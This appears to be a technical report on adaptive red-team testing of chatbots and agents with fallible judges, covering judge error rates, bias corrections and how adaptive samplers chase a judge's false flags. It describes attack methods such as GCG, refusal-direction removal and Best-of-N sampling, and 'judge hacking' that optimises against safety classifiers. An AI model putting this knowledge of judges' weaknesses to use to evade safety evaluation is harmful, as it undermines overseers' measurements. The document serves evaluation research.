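# Sequential experimental design with a fallible evaluation oracle

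## Adaptive testing and the ways an oracle can be wrong

Sequential experimental design is a branch of statistics in which experimenters use earlier results to decide what to measure next and when to stop. Engineers use it to test systems that are too large to check exhaustively, such as driving software in a simulator or a chatbot that might help someone commit fraud. These tests need an oracle, the computer science term for whatever judges whether each result is a failure. The oracle may be a person, a simulator, a classifier (a program trained to sort outputs into classes) or a large language model with written grading instructions.

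Much of the theory assumes an oracle that never errs. *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023) attributes that assumption to most work on active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. Real oracles do err, and because an adaptive test uses earlier verdicts to choose later inputs, one wrong verdict can also change which inputs come next.

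### The loop and its goals

In each round of adaptive testing, the tester, who may be a person or a program, chooses an input, runs the system on it and gets the oracle's verdict on the output. The tester then updates whatever guides the search. This may be a list of promising prompts or a surrogate model, which is a statistical model of the system's behaviour that is fitted to the tests so far and takes little compute to run. After the update, the tester either chooses another input or stops. Using earlier results to choose the next input is called adaptive sampling. If the tester fixed all the inputs in advance, there would be no update step and all the tests could run at once.

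The loop may call its oracle thousands of times, so each call has to use few resources, and oracles that meet this requirement make mistakes. In this report, a "judge" is a fallible oracle of this kind that a tester consults on most or all outputs.

People run the loop for different reasons. The least demanding goal is to find one failure, which engineers call falsification. It is harder to estimate the failure rate, the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the prompts that users send in a month. A tester may also want to map the failure region, the set of inputs on which the system fails, or fails at a rate above a stated threshold. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also lists three goals, but it includes finding the most likely failure instead of mapping the failure region. It links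 estimating the failure probability to acceptance and certification.

These goals favor different searches. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability first, because a search that does this well will also find individual failures, including the most likely one. A fallible oracle complicates the choice because one false flag can end a falsification run without a real failure being found, whereas a tester who knows how often the oracle is wrong can correct an estimated failure rate for its errors.

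### Harm has no label until someone fixes a criterion

Deciding whether a text is harmful takes much more interpretation than deciding whether a car has crashed in a driving simulator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a chatbot that answers a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A program that only searches for refusal phrases classifies this response as harmful because the chatbot did not refuse. A human reader may well judge it harmless. Each verdict is right under some standard, but nobody has stated which standard applies.

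Their review of 76 papers on red teaming, which means attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output, suggests that this is common. Sixty-six of the papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. Only five develop their own definition of harm, while 23 adopt one from earlier work, 23 give none, and 18 leave the definition to the model that judges the output. Some papers do more than one of these.

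Wan and colleagues then held the outputs fixed and changed only the evaluator. They ran two attacks on two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a much-reused dataset, and scored all 2,080 responses with eight evaluators from the literature. For one of the attacks, GCG, which appends a machine-optimised string of characters to the request, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. By those labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3. The eight evaluators gave figures between 1.9% and 7.7%. They unanimously rejected 918 of the GCG responses and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had marked as successes.

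Some of the disagreement is plain error, as when OpenAI's moderation service flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some of it comes from different criteria. The same service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. The cutoff also changes the result. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the same scores gave a success rate of 4.6% when 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The hand labels are one person's reading under a criterion that the same person wrote, and Wan and colleagues treat them as an explicit reference point without claiming that they are the truth.

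In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates are comparable only when they are valid measurements of quantities that it makes sense to compare. They distinguish the success criterion, a precise statement of what counts as undesirable behaviour, from the judge used as a proxy for it. Conclusions should be about the criterion, but an experiment usually yields only the judge's verdicts. Even a perfectly accurate judge can't make up for a poor criterion, such as one that defines harm as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

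The number of tries is also part of the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one method took 392 samples per prompt, chose the highest-scoring one and reached a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG with a single response per prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each sample, the chance of at least one success in 392 samples is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore poor evidence that the sampling method is the better attack.

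This strictness seems to matter less when the difference is large. The other attack in Wan's experiment removes the model's internal direction that governs refusal, and it scored at least 58 percentage points above GCG under all eight evaluators. It is hard to think of a sensible criterion that would reverse that ranking. By contrast, the gap between Llama-2 and Llama-3 under GCG was less than one point by the hand labels. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable than Llama-3 under the HarmBench classifier, a widely used harm detector (4.4% against 1.9%, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests), but less vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation service (3.5% against 7.7%).

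### Measuring a judge against reference labels

Once the designers of an evaluation have a criterion, they can choose whose application of it to treat as correct. A reference label is the verdict of that chosen procedure, which is more expensive than the judge, such as labeling by a trained annotator with a written guideline. The annotator can still be wrong, but an error by the judge is defined as a disagreement with the reference label.

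Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of non-failures that the judge passes, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures. These measures can diverge widely, as they do in Wan's counts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 3 of the 48 labelled successes and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992 responses, giving a sensitivity of 0.94, a specificity of 0.98 and a precision of 0.69. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6, giving a sensitivity of 0.56, a specificity of 0.99 and a precision of 0.82. A tester worried about missed failures would want Llama Guard 3, though the HarmBench classifier might be preferable if false alarms are the greater concern.

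Plain percentage agreement doesn't show any of this. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the annotator on 992 of 1,040, more than 95%. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The eight evaluators' kappas ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

Under good conditions, language model judges can do about as well as people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers to questions. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the models fell within or above the human range. But those graders were given the correct answer, and judgments of harm have no such reference. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested a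 task closer to judging harm, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to sort machine-written text into hateful, not hateful and not applicable. The model matched a human annotator on 788 of 900 samples, or 87.6%. In separating hateful text from the other two categories, it had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a precision of 0.79, and the counts imply a specificity of about 0.91.

### Four kinds of error

Rates like these don't show whether the oracle would give the same verdict if the tester asked again, or which inputs it gets wrong. These two questions distinguish four kinds of error, though a single wrong verdict can belong to more than one.

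If an oracle's noise is independent across queries, the same judge may return a different verdict when given the same output again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each, and asked which answer was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for their pair. The median pair's rate was only 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, but eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% with each judge. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of similar quality, which makes verdicts more likely to flip, and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer comes first.

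A persistent error recurs whenever the same query is repeated. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), a paper on adaptive decision-making, distinguishes measurement error, for which independent noise is a fair model, from applications where repeating a query always gives the same observation. Language-model judges often make persistent errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% over three evaluations of each response, but its scores on mathematics had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.026). In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that were almost perfectly consistent across runs but strongly favoured one position. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the answer in its favoured position about 62% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

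Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so part of that steadiness comes from the setting. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, across eleven judges of student essays, the chosen temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance. Lowering it to 0 reduced the randomness but left the bias nearly unchanged, moving each judge's average severity by no more than 9 points in 1,000. This is why Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that repeated samples at one prompt measure only the noise of text generation, and that a claim about how often a judge is right needs reference labels.

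Error can also depend on the input. Zhu used Claude Haiku 4.5 to mark short science answers against checklists, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. In the hate-speech study by Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human annotator on 36% of the texts from OPT, an older Meta model, mostly by marking harmless text as hateful. It never disagreed on the texts from GPT-5-nano, which mostly refused to answer. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six judges were more consistent on violence and other overt harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. They had no reference labels, so they could not tell whether the judges were correct. Human oracles have the same weakness. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that an annotator who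 can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Asking again about one output will not expose such a pattern, so a tester has to compare verdicts with reference labels in each area.

The remaining kind of error comes from the search itself. A search that moves towards flagged outputs moves towards the judge's mistakes as well as real failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "implicit judge hacking", an attack samples many responses until one is flagged. The Best-of-N attack, for example, samples up to 10,000 per request. In "explicit judge hacking", the attack uses the judge's verdict as the signal to optimise, as GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, does. On a second query, a flag caused by random noise in the judge will probably vanish, while one caused by a quirk of wording will return.

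The same study suggests that such outputs are hard to judge. On 2,746 of them, balanced between harmful and harmless by human label, four published safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The human annotators saw only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the easy refusals, so the result understates how well the four judges would do on an ordinary sample. But an adaptive search also collects flagged outputs, so the result is a reasonable estimate of how well they would do on what such a search finds.

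### An example with 100,000 prompts

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 prompts for a chatbot, 1,000 of which cause failures. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which is slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's specificity on hate speech. The judge flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and misses 100. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 prompts that cause no failure.

The failures and the false flags are both spread unevenly. All the failures lie in Area A. Area B holds requests for fiction, and the chatbot's harmless stories sound harmful, so the judge flags most of them. Area C holds all other requests.

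| Area | Prompts | True failures | Flags | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 900 | 150 |
| B (harmless fiction) | 5,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| C | 90,000 | 0 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,850 | 900 | 4,950 |

At the start, the evaluator can see only the flags for the prompts already run. To learn whether a flag or a pass is correct, the evaluator has to request an audit, which is a reference label for an output that the judge has already scored.

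## How judge errors change the measured failure rate and failure region

If the evaluator in the example ran all 100,000 prompts and reported the judge's flags as failures, the reported failure rate would be 5.85%, compared with a true rate of 1%. A short equation explains the difference. Applying the same equation to one part of the input space at a time shows how the judge's errors change a map of failures.

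### The flagged rate

Let θ be the failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and t its specificity. The judge flags a share θs of all outputs correctly and a share (1 − θ)(1 − t) wrongly, and the flagged rate p is the sum:

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

With θ = 0.01, s = 0.90 and t = 0.95, real failures contribute 0.9 percentage points to the measured failure rate p, and false flags contribute 4.95. Precision is θs/p, or 15.4%, so there are about eleven harmless outputs among those flagged for every two real failures. These figures are the same whether the judge's errors are random or persistent, because they depend only on the average error rates.

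False flags raise the measured failure rate by (1 − θ)(1 − t) and misses lower it by θ(1 − s), which in the example are 4.95 points and 0.1 points. The two cancel only when θ equals (1 − t)/((1 − t) + (1 − s)), which is one third for this judge. The judge overstates the failure rate when θ is below that point and understates it when θ is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same crossing point for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The paper's example judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, so it overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%.

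When failures are rare, a judge has far more chances to raise a false flag than to miss a failure. If the example's judge caught every failure, the flagged rate would rise only from 5.85% to 5.95%. If it instead caught the same share of failures as now but never raised a false flag, the flagged rate would drop to 0.9%. Specificity therefore matters most when choosing a judge to estimate a low failure rate.

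The failure rate below which a judge overcounts failures depends on the judge. Of Wan and colleagues' hand-labelled responses, 48 (4.6%) were successful attacks, but the HarmBench classifier flagged only 33. Its specificity was so high that its crossing point, the true failure rate at which false positives and misses cancel out, was about 1.4%.

The equation can also be written as a straight line, p = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)θ. The intercept, 1 − t, is the flagged rate of a system that never fails, which is 5% in the example. The slope, s + t − 1, is 0.85, so the difference between two systems' flagged rates is 85% of the difference between their true failure rates. If a developer halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the flagged rate falls only from 5.85% to 5.43%, a relative drop of about 7%.

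### The failure region

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so each input x may have its own probability of failure, q(x). If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, the probability of a flag at x is

r(x) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)q(x)

Suppose the evaluator wants the region where the system fails more than 5% of the time. Putting q = 0.05 into the equation gives r = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0925. As long as s + t is greater than 1, a higher failure probability always means a higher flagging probability, so the evaluator can find exactly the same region by selecting inputs with flagging rates above 9.25%. Keeping the threshold at 5% would include every input with any chance of failing. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion to test whether a system's overall failure rate is below a limit.

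Moving the threshold has a price in extra runs. The judge's errors shrink the differences between inputs and make the verdicts near the threshold more variable, so the evaluator needs roughly two and a half times as many runs to place an input on the correct side of the line with the same confidence. (A simulator that returns a noisy score instead of a verdict blurs the boundary in a different way, which calls for a surrogate model.)

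All of this assumes that the judge's error rates are constant, but in the example they aren't. Each prompt in the example either causes a failure or doesn't, so the relevant failure rates are those of whole areas, which are 20% for Area A and zero for Areas B and C. With constant error rates, the judge would flag 22% of Area A and 5% of each of the others, and only Area A would exceed the 9.25% threshold. The judge actually flags 21% of Area A, 60% of Area B and 2% of Area C.

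Area B, the harmless fiction, now makes up half of the estimated region. No threshold on the flagging rate can separate the areas correctly, because the judge flags Area B more often than the area with all the failures. Raising the threshold to between 21% and 60% removes the area with all the failures and keeps Area B, which has none. Raising it above 60% leaves the region empty.

### Solving for the failure rate

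If the evaluator knows s and t, the straight line can be run backwards:

θ = (p + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect screening test results. It requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning s + t > 1. In the example, the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%.

The evaluator subtracts the 5% that false flags would produce by themselves from the observed 5.85%, and only the remaining 0.85 points give information about the failure rate. Even a small error in the assumed specificity can be larger than that difference. In the following table, the flagged rate stays at 5.85% and only the evaluator's beliefs about the judge change.

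| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| 0.96 | 0.90 | 2.2% |
| 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.9% |

Changing the specificity by one percentage point doubles the estimated failure rate or makes it negative, depending on the direction, while changing the sensitivity by ten points hardly affects it. Since a failure rate can't be negative, software usually replaces a negative estimate with zero, as Lee and colleagues' published code does. A reader could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the system doesn't fail.

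The correction can also give the right overall failure rate but the wrong rates for individual areas. Using the overall sensitivity and specificity, the corrected failure rates are 18.8% for Area A, 64.7% for Area B and −3.5% for Area C. Their average, weighted by the number of prompts, is exactly the correct 1%, so an evaluator who checked only the overall rate would miss the errors.

A correct map needs a separate correction for each part of the input space, using the judge's error rates there. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove that this recovers the true rate if, in every part, the judge is informative and the labelled data include both failures and successes. The judge's specificity in Area B is only 0.40, so false flags alone would produce a flagging rate of 60%. The observed rate is also 60%, so the corrected failure rate is zero.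 In this special case, the evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity, which can't be measured in Area B because there are no failures there.

But the evaluator has to know that Area B needs separate treatment, and needs labels from every area. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a series of actions, and divided the agents' runs into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use. They required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures per group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this standard covered only 20.9% of the runs to be evaluated. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80.5%, but the average error of the estimated success rate was still 7.7 percentage points.

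When labels are missing, the data may support only a range for the success rate. In one simulation, a fifth of the runs had no usable labels. Counting those runs as all failures gave a success rate of 44.5%, and counting them as all successes gave 64.5%. The true rate of 52.5% was within this range, but extrapolating from the short runs gave 43.1%, which was below it.

### Calibration labels and the confidence interval

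In practice an evaluator estimates s and t from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that have both a verdict from the judge and a reference label. Lee and colleagues work out how the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Suppose the judge alone scores n outputs, and the calibration set has m₀ non-failures and m₁ failures. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

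[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

The first term is ordinary sampling error in the flagged rate, the next comes from not knowing the specificity exactly, and the last comes from not knowing the sensitivity. Dividing by (s + t − 1)² inflates all of them, and the inflation is severe for a judge close to guessing. (Lee and colleagues count correct answers where the example counts failures, but the algebra is the same.)

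The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, with some adjustments for small samples. The main adjustment adds one correct and one wrong imaginary verdict to each half of the calibration set, so that a judge with 20 correct verdicts out of 20 doesn't count as perfect.

Suppose the evaluator treats the 100,000 prompts as a sample from a longer stream of traffic and collects 1,000 calibration labels, 500 of each type. Without the small-sample adjustments, the estimate is 1.0% plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, giving an interval of zero to 3.2%. More than 99% of the variance comes from estimating the judge's specificity, so running another million prompts past the judge would barely narrow the interval.

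An even split therefore wastes labels. Lee and colleagues propose setting the ratio m₀/m₁ to about (1/p − 1) times the square root of (1 − t)/(1 − s). The evaluator labels a small pilot set, perhaps ten of each type, to roughly estimate s and t, then divides the remaining labels according to the ratio. In the example the ratio is about 11 to 1, or 919 non-failures and 81 failures, and the margin falls from 2.2 points to 1.7. The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, which is a poor approximation when most flags are false. Minimising the variance exactly would require a ratio of about 72 to 1, but this would only reduce the margin to 1.6 points.

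Finding the 81 failures may be hard, because at a failure rate of 1% the evaluator would have to label about 8,100 random outputs. Failures are fifteen times as common among flagged outputs, but failures found there can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The judge has flagged all of them, so the estimate would be 100%. The evaluator could instead use failures from an older labelled dataset, provided the judge makes the same errors on them as on the new system's outputs.

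The corrected interval works well when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 at 21 true rates, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates near the crossing point. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true win rates in 95% to 99% of repeated trials.

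Correcting for judge errors can make the ranking of the six models less accurate when few labels are available for calibration. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a tenth of the data for calibration, the raw verdicts gave the correct order in 86 of 100 trials and the corrected ones in only 46. A judge that makes similar errors on every model already preserves their order, and correcting each model's results with its own noisy estimates of those errors can scramble it. With 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected verdicts gave the correct order in 75 trials and the raw ones in 61. With Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker judge, correction helped even with few labels, raising the number of trials with the correct order from 0 to 37.

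### When reference labels alone do better

An evaluator with a budget for 1,000 reference labels could instead label 1,000 random outputs and count the failures, without using the judge. In the example, this gives a smaller margin (0.6 points) than correcting the judge's 100,000 nearly free verdicts (1.7 points).

Lee and colleagues give the condition under which the corrected judge wins. If judge verdicts are unlimited and the calibration set is a large random sample, the judge needs

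θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)t(1 − t) + θs(1 − s)] / (s + t − 1)²

The left side is the variance of one reference label, and the right side is what the same label contributes after the correction. In the example, the right side is 0.066, nearly seven times the left side's 0.0099, so the judge is the worse choice. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be the better choice at failure rates between about 8% and 86%. At a failure rate of 1%, it would need a specificity above roughly 0.993. Even at a failure rate of one half, the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 0.85.

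None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences. Both benchmarks compare models with each other, and win rates in such comparisons often lie well away from 0 and 1. Safety evaluations of a system that rarely fails are probably harder for the judge, unless its specificity is very high.

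### Error rates that are only estimated or bounded

The comparison above slightly understates the judge's value because it uses the reference labels only for calibration. Labels from a random sample of outputs are also direct evidence about the failure rate. A likelihood method uses them for both purposes by choosing the values of θ, s and t that make the paired labels and verdicts, together with the verdicts on unlabelled outputs, most probable.

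*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the large-sample variance of this estimate, which is never higher than the variance from the labels alone. The reduction depends on the squared correlation between verdict and label. In the example this is only 0.13, so even with unlimited judge verdicts, 1,000 labels would be worth only about 1,150. If the evaluator knew s and t exactly, 100,000 verdicts would cut the variance by a factor of 14. Nearly all of the possible reduction therefore depends on knowing s and t more precisely than 1,000 labels allow. Feng and colleagues call this shortfall the "Oracle Gap".

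Shen and colleagues try to close some of it with constrained maximum likelihood, which keeps s and t, the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, inside intervals that the evaluator builds from the labelled data. By default these are 75% credible intervals, which hold the true value with 75% probability given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. Tight intervals make the estimate steadier but bias it if the true rates lie outside them.

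When the failure rate is 1%, an error in the assumed false-positive rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, so a confident guess about the false-positive rate is riskier. Fixing either rate at an assumed value reduces variance, but this benefit shrinks as the data grow, while the bias does not. A slightly wrong fixed value can therefore help when labels are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful.

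On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best methods that treat all outputs alike. Fitting separate error rates for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by over 30% when there were few labels. The theory covers fixed values of s and t, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover intervals built from the same labels as the estimate.

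Sometimes the evaluator only needs to decide whether the failure rate is below a limit, rather than estimate it. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues assume that the system is at or above the limit and certify it only if the flagged rate is too low to be consistent with that assumption. They convert the limit into a flagging rate, as for the failure region, and then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty in the flagged rate and in both of the judge's error rates.

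Suppose the limit is 5%, and a random sample of 1,000 labels contains 10 failures and 990 non-failures. If the estimated error rates match the true ones, the converted limit is 9.25%, and limiting the risk of wrongly certifying a bad system to 5% lowers the cutoff to about 7.9%. The observed 5.85% is below the cutoff, so the system passes. With fewer labels, the cutoff would be lower and passing would be harder, so the test would err on the side of caution, as a safety test should.

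Feng and colleagues' theorem bounds the risk of wrongful certification by the chosen level plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow, although they describe this as a finite-sample guarantee. One of those samples is the set of labelled failures, and ten failures is a small sample. They warn that the normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases.

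They also derive a condition for the judge-based test to be more likely to pass a good system than a test on the labels alone. The example's judge misses that condition by a factor of about nine. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their test. That method takes the judge's overall rate and adds the average gap between label and verdict in a labelled sample. They argue for modelling the judge's errors explicitly because it lets an evaluator see what is wrong with the judge and choose a better one.

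### Error rates borrowed from another system

Labels are expensive, so evaluators like to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every system it scores. Sensitivity and specificity describe how the judge treats failures and non-failures, so they need not change when failures become more or less common. Lee and colleagues offer some support for reusing them, from a simulation in which the judge's error rates were identical in the calibration and test data, an assumption they list among their limitations. The true accuracy was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased across that range, but prediction-powered inference did not, because it needs labels from the same distribution as the test data.

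Ameur and colleagues work out what happens when the assumption fails. They suppose that the judge is not told which system produced an output and treats identical outputs identically. If its accuracy depends on features of the output, such as length, and two systems produce different mixtures of those features, its average error rates can differ between the systems even though it grades both in the same way.

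Let s₀ and t₀ be the sensitivity and specificity on the calibration data, and s_a and t_a the averages on system a, whose true rate is θ_a. The judge's flagged rate for system a is θ_a s_a + (1 − θ_a)(1 − t_a). Putting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula with s₀ and t₀, and then subtracting θ_a, leaves the bias:

B_a = [θ_a(s_a − s₀) + (1 − θ_a)(t₀ − t_a)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Ameur and colleagues prove that the corrected rate converges to θ_a + B_a as the data grow. The bias B_a is zero only if the two terms in its numerator are both zero or cancel. Collecting more verdicts, or more labels on the calibration system, makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Two systems are ranked in the wrong order when the difference between their biases has the opposite sign to the true difference between their rates and is larger in magnitude.

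Suppose a company replaces an older chatbot, which fails on 2% of prompts, with a newer one that fails on 1%. The evaluator measured the judge's sensitivity as 0.90 and its specificity as 0.95 on the older chatbot's outputs. The newer chatbot often answers with stories, and the judge's specificity on its outputs is 0.93.

| Chatbot | True failure rate | Judge's specificity | Flagged rate | Corrected with the older chatbot's error rates |
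|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2% | 0.95 | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Newer | 1% | 0.93 | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The newer chatbot is twice as safe but appears clearly worse, because the bias in its measured failure rate is 0.99 × 0.02/0.85, or 2.3 points, and the true difference is one point. A 0.9-point drop in specificity would have been enough to reverse the order. The full two-point drop doesn't require unusual behavior from the judge. If the judge treated stories as it does in Area B and ordinary answers as it does in Area C, the newer chatbot would only have to turn about 3.4% of its harmless answers into stories. Sensitivity would have to change far more to reverse the order. The evaluator, still assuming a sensitivity of 0.90, would rank the two wrongly only if the judge's sensitivity on the older chatbot were below about 0.48.

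Judge errors can also distort raw scores. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a company deciding whether to release a product change that raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. A judge with a sensitivity to good outputs of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on both versions would measure an improvement of 1.7 points instead of 2, which is harmless. If its sensitivity is three points lower on the new version only, it approves 58.55% of the old outputs and 58.3% of the new ones, so the improvement looks like a small decline. Schultzberg mentions a judge's preference for its own writing as one possible cause of such a difference in sensitivity.

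Some evidence suggests that error rates do vary this much in practice. AgentRewardBench contains runs by web-browsing agents, with expert labels and verdicts from several automatic judges. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three of these judges, which they did not rerun. In that analysis, "sensitivity" is the share of successful runs that the judge recognised as successes, so low sensitivity means many false alarms when counting failures.

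| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third of runs | Sensitivity, longest third of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

The longest third includes runs that hit a cap on their length. The earlier analysis also corrected each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents. The corrected success rates ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues caution that length itself may not cause the drop, since long runs may also be harder or fail in different ways. The cause doesn't matter for the correction, because an agent with longer runs gets a different error rate either way.

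Their own test used four partly simulated agents. Even with the exact average error rates for the calibration data, the borrowed correction was off by as much as 24.5 points. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits of each agent's own runs kept the largest bias below 0.3 points.

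## Why adaptive search collects the judge's mistakes

A judge's average error rates depend on the mix of outputs it scores, so they can change in every round of an adaptive search. A sampler that draws more outputs like those the judge has flagged can make these error rates much worse.

### Where a sampler that follows flags ends up

Suppose the evaluator in the example has run enough prompts to know roughly how often the judge flags each area, and wants to run the remaining tests where flags are common. One option is to allocate tests to each area in proportion to its flags. Area B has 3,000 of the 5,850 flags, so it gets 51% of the tests. Area A, which contains every real failure, gets 18%.

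A greedy sampler always picks the area with the highest flag rate so far. After 20 prompts in each area, the judge would typically have flagged about 12 in Area B, 4 in Area A and at most one in Area C, so the sampler keeps testing Area B. From then on the judge flags 60% of the tests, and none of them is a real failure.

| | Original distribution | In proportion to flags | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
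| Tests in Area A | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Tests in Area B | 5% | 51% | 100% |
| Tests in Area C | 90% | 31% | 0% |
| Flagged rate | 5.85% | 35.2% | 60% |
| True failures per test | 1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 9.2% | 0% |

Allocating tests in proportion to flags finds more real failures per test than random sampling, because Area A also gets more than its usual share of tests. But the flagged rate rises sixfold while the true failure rate rises 3.6 times, so an evaluator who watches only the flags will think the search is going much better than it is.

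The greedy sampler goes to the wrong area because the judge's false flags are spread unevenly. Evenly spread errors slow a search down without misdirecting it. If the judge had the same error rates everywhere, it would flag Area A most often, and the sampler would settle there, where a fifth of the prompts cause failures.

### Importance sampling

Evaluators concentrate their tests because measuring how often rare failures occur takes so many tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that an evaluator who samples at random needs about 10 million tests to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million.

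Importance sampling can need far fewer. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution Q that favours likely failures, instead of from the original distribution P, and gives each result an importance weight to make up for this:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

N is the number of tests, zᵢ is the i-th input drawn from Q, and f is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure on an input that Q picks ten times as often as P counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every failure-causing input that P can.

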